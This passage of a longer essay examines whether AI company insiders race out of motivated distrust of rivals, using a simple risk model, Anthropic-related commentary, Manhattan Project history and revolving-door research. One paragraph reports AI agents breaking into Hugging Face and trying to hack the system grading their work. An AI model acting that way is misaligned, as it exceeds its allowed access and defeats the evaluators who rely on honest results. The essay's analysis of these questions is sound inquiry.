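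Amodei thinks a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead. A month earlier, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, he had called the race to the top "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company further back can still raise standards somewhat.

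There is some evidence that companies copy one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have copied Anthropic's RSP, though Meta took 17 months to publish its own framework. Amodei's story about candidates is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever practice Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it.

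The blogger Scott Alexander makes a blunter case for racing. He wants to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which careful companies build very powerful AI as early as they can, spend their lead making it safer, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. He objects to a campaign urging staff to stop work unilaterally and raise the alarm, although he would prefer a global pause to either approach. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

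Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had warned that not building the technology might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", which is an argument about who builds it first. So he relies on two claims, that a leader sets an example and that a rival's lead would be dangerous, and someone could accept either without the other.

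### When racing lowers the risk

Let r be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads when AI becomes dangerous, and s the risk if one's own side leads. Racing raises one's own chance of leading by a. It also adds e to everyone's risk, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. If one's own side would have led with probability p anyway, the total risk is

without racing: p × s + (1 − p) × r

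with racing: (p + a) × s + (1 − p − a) × r + e

Subtracting one from the other shows that racing lowers the total risk only if

a(r − s) > e

The probability p has dropped out. It doesn't matter how likely one's side was to lead already, only how much racing changes that.

Suppose s is 10% and a is 0.2. If r is 20%, racing lowers total risk if e is under 2 percentage points. If r is really 12%, e must be under 0.4 points. The last column below assumes that racing adds 1 point to everyone's risk. All figures are illustrative.

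| Risk if a rival leads (r) | Largest e that justifies racing | Change in total risk if e is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | falls by 1 point |
| 15% | 1 point | no change |
| 12% | 0.4 points | rises by 0.6 points |
| 10% | 0 | rises by 1 point |

With these numbers, an insider who puts r at 16% should race and one who puts it at 14% should not. Nobody can estimate the risk from a rival that precisely, so the decision rests on an impression of the rival's character, and insiders have reasons to keep thinking badly of the rival. Overrating one's own side has the same effect. If r is 20% but s is really 18%, the gap is again 2 points and e must again be under 0.4.

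More fear strengthens the case for racing. If r is 40% and s is 20%, the gap doubles, and so does the extra risk that racing can justify. People who are sincerely alarmed can therefore end up working as fast as people who aren't.

The calculation also assumes that the rival won't respond. Suppose two companies each believe that the risk is 10% if they lead and 20% if the other does, and that racing would raise their chance of leading by 20 points but add 1 point to the risk whoever leads. Each decides to race. Their efforts cancel out, so neither is more likely to lead, and the total risk has risen by 2 points. By their own estimates, both would have preferred that neither raced. But neither gains by stopping alone, since that would remove 1 point of risk and add 2 by making the rival more likely to lead.

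A contributor to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, described AI companies that each believed they were more careful than their competitors and so continued developing AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all of them to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

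A slowdown that binds every company reduces e without changing who leads, so even someone with a very low opinion of the rival should want one, provided the rival would keep to it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted as So8res), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one can do it more safely than the competition. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei's proposals for a coordinated slowdown go some way towards this, but Soares thinks Anthropic has not gone nearly far enough.

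The inequality leaves out the race to the top, in which a leader's example lowers everyone's risk. If b is the size of that reduction, the condition becomes a(r − s) + b > e. If a company in second place can also set an example, as Amodei accepts, b should include only the extra influence of being first. This benefit depends on rivals being willing to learn, not on a low opinion of them. If they do learn, r falls and it matters less who leads.

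Plan C depends heavily on s, because the careful company is supposed to use its lead to lower the risk. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 thinks Anthropic is following roughly this plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. If s is only 10% because the plan assumes a year of safety work, then with a month's lead it may be close to r.

### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

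Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published in November, he argued that Anthropic's reason for racing gives it an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because the more charitably it views OpenAI and Sam Altman, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds.

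Zarkesh used this to explain how the company's strategy had changed. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable. He said safety policies, including a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, had also given way to competitive pressure. He was gradually disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before the company would take a decision that risked falling behind.

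The same incentive affects individuals. People who joined Anthropic to do good find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and a reckless rival makes the thought easier to dismiss. Zarkesh found it harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He had doubts while he worked there, but wrote that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Jacob Coxon, who also resigned from Anthropic, told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

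Zarkesh still described Anthropic's founding premise as sincere and Amodei as driven by immense care for the world. He praised the company's published alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to warn the public. He also listed recent sacrifices that no rival had forced on it, such as bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

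Those sacrifices may not slow AI progress much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect, perhaps delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company kept it up as AI took over the work. The training delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices, but not that it will accept losing its lead.

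### Replies to Zarkesh

Some rivals may in fact be worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Amodei wrote that they had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. CA23, who criticises Anthropic's strategy at length, considers it obvious that Anthropic's models show less ordinary misbehaviour than OpenAI's. This evidence suggests that r is higher than s but doesn't show by how much. Today's misbehaviour may also be a poor predictor of which company would keep control of a much more capable system.

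OpenAI's leaders have moved towards Anthropic's position. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Such statements require little sacrifice, but OpenAI gave up something more valuable on 22 November, when it published figures on how quickly its base models were improving at predicting text, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch" but acknowledged that OpenAI might expect to benefit from a slowdown that used this measure.

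Insiders can use such events to test themselves. If their opinion of OpenAI fell after the Hugging Face break-in, it should have risen at least slightly after the disclosure. If it only falls, loyalty is probably part of the reason. OpenAI staff can test their view of Anthropic the same way, since they have just as much motive to think it sanctimonious or power-hungry.

Another reply is that a company that lags behind has little influence. Governments listen to commercially successful companies, and few researchers would copy the practices of a company whose models nobody uses. This is a good argument against falling far behind, but not for being first. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about. METR and Apollo Research have gained access to OpenAI without building frontier models, though they can't show that a safer model is possible by training one.

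Calvin had cited an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, and Amodei's later essay contradicts the comment. The comment is still revealing, because a belief that safety work is impossible from second place would justify almost any step to stay first.

Zarkesh's surroundings have shaped his view too. Before writing, he had hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and people at other AI companies. Many of them probably had a low opinion of Anthropic, and some worked for its competitors. He also has his resignation to justify. His sense that he sees clearly after leaving is therefore no more reliable than an employee's sense of seeing clearly inside. But readers can check his account of the changing strategy for themselves, because Anthropic published many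 of the policies. His argument about incentives would also hold if he had never worked there. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

### The national version

Fear of China works the same way as fear of a rival company, and the scientists who feared a German atomic bomb reasoned similarly. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the US to restrict exports of advanced chips to China while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that backing export controls did not conflict with his long-standing worry about races, and that he feared a race between evenly matched countries.

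The same fear makes his own proposals harder to defend. Within days of his September essay, Leavy used it against him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). The similarity between companies' and nations' reasoning also troubled Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he found plan C more thoughtful in tone than openly jingoistic calls for American dominance but almost identical in practice, since both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate.

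For China, r combines two dangers. An authoritarian government might use powerful AI to dominate other countries, or its developers might lose control of it. The risk of domination gives democracies a reason to care who leads. The risk of losing control depends on how careful the developers are, and American developers in a hurry may be no more careful than Chinese ones. An insider who counts domination as a catastrophe in r should also include in s the chance that an American company or government abuses the same power.

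In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI were powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it is unclear why the US would still control it.

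Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then racing to build it risks a war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that rival states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether good evidence about the other side can change a country's decision depends on which outcome each country prefers most. Suppose that each values joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and restraint while the other races at 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better whenever q is above one half, so such evidence can change the decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than joint restraint,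 say 4 instead of 2. Racing would then be better whatever the other side did, and only enforcement could stop it.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) in effect assumes a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the military and business advantages of leading would tempt every government to break a moratorium, that governments would resist inspection, and that nobody could force a large country to comply even after catching it cheating. Whether that assumption is right depends largely on whether governments believe the winner could control what it built, because a government that expects to lose control has little to gain by racing alone.

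Lifland proposes that the US find out whether China would agree to slow down. The US would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by the US alone would not be enough. A pause would also use up part of that lead, which would be a serious loss if China turned out to be racing all along.

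Evidence for a high r would include Chinese companies speeding up during an American pause, or China refusing inspections that the US had offered to accept on the same terms. Evidence against it would include China letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, or a Chinese company holding back a profitable model on safety grounds. Amodei welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, and another sign will be whether China uses it to report its own failures. Conversations with staff at other American companies corrected Zarkesh's mistaken picture of them, but most insiders have no colleagues in Chinese companies who could correct theirs.

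## Atomic scientists and the weapons establishment, 1939 to 1954

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also feared a rival whose progress they could not see. German chemists had split the uranium atom in late 1938, and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian émigré at Princeton, thought Nazi Germany would probably build the first bomb. In July 1939, he and another Hungarian physicist, Leo Szilard, urged Albert Einstein to write a warning, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb*. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt helped start the American programme.

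In 1942 the US Army took over the research, which became the Manhattan Project, and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The scientists worked mainly in Chicago, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. Many of them disliked building the bomb but joined because they thought it would be far worse for Hitler to have it first. Historians have since read the project's secret files, but they cannot yet read those of AI companies.

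### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, reached Los Alamos in early 1944 with a British team. He thought the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes how he lost that reason. In March 1944 Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat also saw that the American effort was so large that Germany was unlikely to finish first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave.

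The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could show that the agents had invented the rest. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

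Rotblat also asked himself why others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they could debate the bomb's use after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

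He was writing forty years later and gave no numbers. The Army had forbidden him to discuss the question once he gave notice. He also wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in another war.

Rotblat may simply have known more than most of his colleagues. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report*, from the Chicago laboratory, that they had worried about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Lamperti notes that American investigators had established by late 1944 that there was no German bomb, but that the Army did not tell the Los Alamos scientists, who gradually worked it out. Some of those who kept working that winter may therefore still have feared a German bomb. That fear had no basis after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, recalled that nobody slowed down.

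The project's leaders had never shared Rotblat's limited aim. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, quotes the minutes of a May 1943 committee discussion of the first target. The committee favoured a Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. This was an unusually frank statement of the motive behind escalation of commitment. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go on.

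### Wilson's meeting

Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. In early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers and suggested that he drop the idea. Wilson went ahead and invited him to come. About twenty people met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Wilson described these events in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982.

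Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. The group feared that if nobody demonstrated the bomb, the military would keep it secret after the war and the new organisation would plan the peace without knowing it existed. They left agreeing that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

None of them had joined for that reason, though it may have been a good one. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had been telling people at Los Alamos for months that the bomb would change relations between nations. But that argument supported the work they were already doing, and its chief advocate was Oppenheimer, the director, whose project would have suffered most if they had stopped. It also depended on a demonstration, which the scientists had no power to arrange, and Wilson kept pressing Oppenheimer for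 one. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations from histories of the project, includes Wilson's later comment that he felt betrayed when the bomb exploded over Japan without a demonstration.

In 1970 Wilson wrote that Germany's defeat had not caused him to re-examine his part in the work, that none of his friends had raised the question either, and that he regretted not having left. This is hard to reconcile with his account of the meeting. The meeting may have settled the matter for him, so that he did not reopen it when Germany surrendered a few weeks or months later. In another interview he said that leaving "was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had done so. Rotblat had left, but the Army had made sure that his colleagues didn't know why.

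Wilson was also enjoying himself. He recalled in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that he turned down the job of division head until Enrico Fermi, the laboratory's leading experimental physicist, offered to discuss physics with him every week. He joked that everyone has a price, and that this was his for becoming an administrator. In March 1945, at about the time of the meeting, Oppenheimer gave Wilson's division three or four months to prepare the measurements for the first test explosion. Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, told the BBC that under the time pressure he forgot to think about why he had joined.

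Wilson and Feynman recall that when the facts changed, they carried on without asking whether their reason for being there still held. Neither reports that the Army or Oppenheimer persuaded him to see the bomb differently, so an observer who looked for co-optation only in altered opinions would have found very little at Los Alamos. Few people look for a reason to leave a group they feel they belong to, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists there, said he had never seen such a spirit of belonging in any other group. He said people remembered their time there as the great time of their lives.

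### The dissent in Chicago

The Chicago scientists had solved their main problems by 1944, and Byers thinks the slower pace gave them time to think about the future. Younger staff held seminars about the future despite an Army order to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled that he had no idea senior colleagues were already exploring the same questions, because security rules kept the groups apart.

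The senior group, seven scientists under the physicist James Franck, finished its report on 11 June 1945. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would shock other countries and make it very hard to reach an agreement on controlling nuclear weapons. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the government thought an agreement was hopeless, they wanted it to keep the bomb secret for as long as possible, since using it would start an arms race. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

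Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, passed the report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Byers reads Compton's covering note as an attempt to blunt the report. Compton assured Stimson that a panel of scientists would consider the question within days, and wrongly claimed that the report had left out the main arguments for using the bomb. The panel's four members were Compton himself, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

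The panel replied on 16 June. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, admitted that scientists disagreed, but wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that scientists had no special competence to solve political or military problems. On 1 June, ten days before the Franck group finished writing, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had already recommended using it against Japan.

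Szilard then wrote a petition, dated 3 July, asking Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened it to win more support. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people in Chicago signed this version, including Szilard. Another 67 people at Oak Ridge signed a version that called for a demonstration first. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, found about 150 names in the archives across the different versions, as he describes in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*.

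Compton had meanwhile asked for a poll of the Chicago staff. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled. Each person chose one option and put its number in an envelope.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
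| Give a demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's operations for Groves, added the first two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. Adding the second and third rows shows that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Both sums are correct, but the most popular option was vague, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from an explosion over an empty bay to the destruction of a naval base. Still, 85% of voters chose something other than the most effective immediate use, which the government was planning.

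### How the dissent disappeared

The petition failed for several reasons, most of which came from how the Army ran the project. Groves let people know only what their jobs required. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), many workers did not know they were making a bomb, so relatively few people at any site could consider signing. At Oak Ridge the military stopped the petition from circulating, on the grounds that it implied the country had a usable weapon.

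Edward Teller, a Los Alamos physicist and a friend of Szilard's, had a copy of Szilard's petition to circulate there and decided not to. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and that he was ashamed of having given in. But Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, gave different reasons at the time. He worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, he had "no hope of clearing my conscience", and the accident of having invented the weapon gave scientists no special say in its use. He even thought that using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. Restricted Data's *Martian Perspectives* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, contrasts this letter with Teller's later claims to have opposed the bombing. The contrast is a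 reason to treat the regrets of other elderly physicists, including Wilson's, with some care.

Szilard wanted his petition to go straight to the president, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton. Compton sent it to Nichols, who took until 25 July to forward it to Groves, and Groves delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and neither Truman nor Stimson seems to have seen the petition.

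According to a 1946 War Department memorandum, nobody had passed the petition on because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the president was abroad, and the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the panel. The panel did give scientists a hearing, and its members probably believed what they wrote. But it also gave officials an excuse to ignore about 150 people who disagreed with it, much like the formal co-optation that Selznick described at the Tennessee Valley Authority.

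When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified as secret, and it stayed secret until 1958. An officer suggested to Szilard that publication might lead readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. While he was still collecting signatures, Groves had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser to look for evidence against Szilard. Somebody in the project later drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text with the signers' positions, thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. This is plausible, but he infers it from the lists themselves.

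Szilard's petition would probably have changed nothing even if it had reached Truman. Byers reports that historians believe Truman decided on 1 June to use the bomb, and Szilard said in a 1960 interview that he had not expected to affect events but wanted scientists to go on record.

### After Hiroshima

Once the bomb was public, the scientists had much more influence. Associations from the sites combined to form the Federation of American Scientists, and their members lobbied Congress not to leave atomic energy under military control. In 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists also campaigned for international control, but the American and Soviet governments never agreed on a plan. Wilson helped organise the scientists at Los Alamos and then refused to do any more secret work.

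In 1949 the commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, had to advise on whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Its members, who included several leading Manhattan Project scientists, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Most signed a statement that the country should never produce such a weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos but refused to move there, went further and called it "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite every country to pledge not to develop it.

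These people had spent years close to power and still told the government what it didn't want to hear, which counts against the idea that weapons work had permanently captured their judgement. It may have helped that they were part-time advisers with university posts, whose daily work did not depend on the answer.

Truman overruled opponents of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the programme went ahead. Hans Bethe had publicly opposed it, but he joined after the Korean War began that June, as did Fermi. Ken Ford, a student who arrived at Los Alamos in 1950, recalled how much he gained from working with both. Bethe later explained that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he hoped to be a force for disarmament from the inside. He had also hoped to find that the bomb was impossible.

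The outbreak of war and an elected president's decision gave Bethe and Fermi new facts to consider, but neither fact shows that a weapon that was evil in any light had stopped being so. There is no sign that Bethe's presence slowed the hydrogen bomb, which the US first tested in 1952. But in 1958 he chaired a government panel on how to detect secret nuclear tests, and he helped make the case for the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests. A physicist who had refused all secret work could hardly have done that. Insiders can rarely know in advance whether staying will give them this kind of influence.

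Oppenheimer changed his position too, after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. At a 1954 hearing on whether he could be trusted with secrets, he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. The accusations mostly concerned his left-wing associations before the war, but also included his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The board decided against him two to one. Wilson thought the deeper cause was a quarrel with the Air Force over strategy. Rabi testified that if the government didn't want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply have stopped asking for it.

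In 1945 Oppenheimer advised Robert Wilson not to hold his meeting and Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition. He gave his own advice through official channels for nine years, but still lost his security clearance in 1954. Other scientists probably noticed, though it is unknown how many kept quiet as a result.

### War, duty, curiosity and honest belief

The war is an obvious alternative to co-optation as an explanation for why so few people stopped working on the bomb. Harold Agnew, a young physicist who later directed Los Alamos, told the San Diego Reader in *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later* that many of his school friends had already been killed. Japan had also captured the New Mexico National Guard in the Philippines, and people at Los Alamos knew about the death march that followed. Rotblat himself said, in an interview kept by the National Security Archive,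 that Japan's cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's minds about the bomb. Anger at the enemy came from the war rather than the scientists' employer, though it made the employer's work easier.

Many scientists also believed that using the bomb would save lives, as did Stimson and many others who had never worked in a laboratory. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had the same information as the rest of the Interim Committee but dissented, and he told Truman that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary. After the war an official US survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bomb, and historians still disagree about it. Since informed people without a stake in the project disagreed, a scientist's belief that the bomb would save lives is no evidence of co-optation.

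Teller also gave curiosity as a reason in July 1945, before the bombs were used, which strengthens the evidence from Rotblat's recollections. Most physicists were already curious when they arrived, so curiosity didn't require a change of view, but an organisation can encourage it, as Oppenheimer did when he sent Fermi to recruit Wilson.

Nearly all the dissent came from scientists at Chicago, who had time to think, and almost none from those at Los Alamos, who were in the final rush to build the bomb. Deadlines may explain the difference, but the sites also differed in other ways. Oppenheimer discouraged the petition at Los Alamos, and nobody polled the staff there. A secret ballot might have shown that they also wanted a demonstration.

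Duty, anger and a sincere belief about Japan can therefore account for many decisions to stay. They explain less well why, after May 1945, people who had joined because of Germany hardly discussed whether to stay. Victor Weisskopf, another senior physicist at Los Alamos, said that the thought of quitting had not crossed his mind, which suggests that he never weighed the German surrender against the war with Japan.

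### What carries over to AI

The atomic scientists earned salaries, and some worried about their careers, but they held no equity. A fascinating problem, a hard deadline, a gifted leader and heavy secrecy were enough to keep nearly all of them at work. Equity adds to these pressures at an AI company, but its effect can't be measured from the atomic scientists' case.

Leaving an AI company is far easier than leaving the Manhattan Project was. Rotblat needed permission and had to lie about his reasons. Young men who gave up war work risked being drafted, and some of the petition's signers were already soldiers. Staff at AI companies can resign within weeks and usually say why, within the limits of their contracts, so staying is better evidence of what a person wants than it was in 1945. AI companies also lose many of their critics, whereas Los Alamos kept Wilson, so selection probably shapes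 opinion more inside an AI company than it did there.

The scientists' original reason for joining could also disappear, and it did when investigators went to Germany and found no bomb. Wilson regretted that he failed to notice this. Someone who works on AI because a rival company or China might otherwise get there first will probably never get such news, since there will always be some competitor, so they may be even less likely to stop and reconsider.

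Staff at AI companies have more power over how their work is used than the atomic scientists had. The president and the Army decided what to do with the bomb. Szilard dated his final petition the day after the first successful test, when the government no longer needed most of the signers. An AI company needs its researchers to build the next model, so their threat to leave can still influence the company after a release, at least until AI systems can do the research themselves. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how effective such a threat can be when employees make it together.

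The use of official channels may be the most useful part of the comparison with AI companies. Szilard's petition spent thirteen days passing between offices while the Army prepared the attack, and the scientific panel's advice then became a reason not to read it. A company that releases a new model every few months can similarly delay an internal objection until after a release, without anyone rejecting it. Employees told to raise concerns with a safety committee could ask who reads the objections, whether that person can delay a release, and whether they will get an answer before the release.

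## Officials, regulators and their next jobs

The atomic scientists felt pressure from the project they already worked for, but officials who oversee an industry can also feel pressure from their next employer, because the companies they regulate often pay much more than the government. Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people between regulators and the industries they regulate. They have better data on it than anyone has on AI companies, because patent offices and courts record who made each decision, and online CVs show where those people went next.

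### Three theories of the revolving door

The best-known theory is quid pro quo, in which officials go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official. A court sentenced her to nine months in jail for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease from Boeing, her future employer. Few cases are this blatant, and quid pro quo doesn't require an agreement, since an official who merely avoids annoying a likely employer has much the same effect.

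According to the human capital theory, companies hire officials for their skill, so officials improve their job prospects by doing their current job well. A government lawyer who hopes to defend banks one day has a reason to win big cases against them. The theory predicts strict officials but not necessarily good rules, since officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules gain when the rules are complicated.

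Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook without thinking about a job there. Kwak (2014) called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, and argued that officials more readily accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank. One of the bank's executives mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

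Kwak admits that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, because any belief an official picks up from an industry will also have a respectable justification. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators could sincerely think that looser rules would make credit cheaper. Outsiders judging AI insiders face the same difficulty.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure cultural capture by surveying the staff of two Dutch financial supervisors. They asked whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, and whether people said "we" when they talked about the sector. Staff who had worked longer in the sector identified with it more. Those who identified with it more rated their own work lower, unless they felt a strong bond with supervision as a profession.

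Veltrop and de Haan's study only weakly supports the theory. It asked people to guess how their boss would rate them, and a poor rating is not the same as leniency. Years in the industry had a correlation of only 0.17 with identifying with it, so they accounted for about 3% of the differences in how strongly people identified. But the result about professional identity is plausible, and it matters for AI because many of the government's testers think of themselves as safety researchers first.

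### Strict officials who got good jobs

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. deHaan and colleagues judged each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

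Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages than the others, but did not differ on the other two measures. The results were clearest for those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with joining an average firm, joining one in the top quarter for this specialism was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. These results are the opposite of what quid pro quo predicts.

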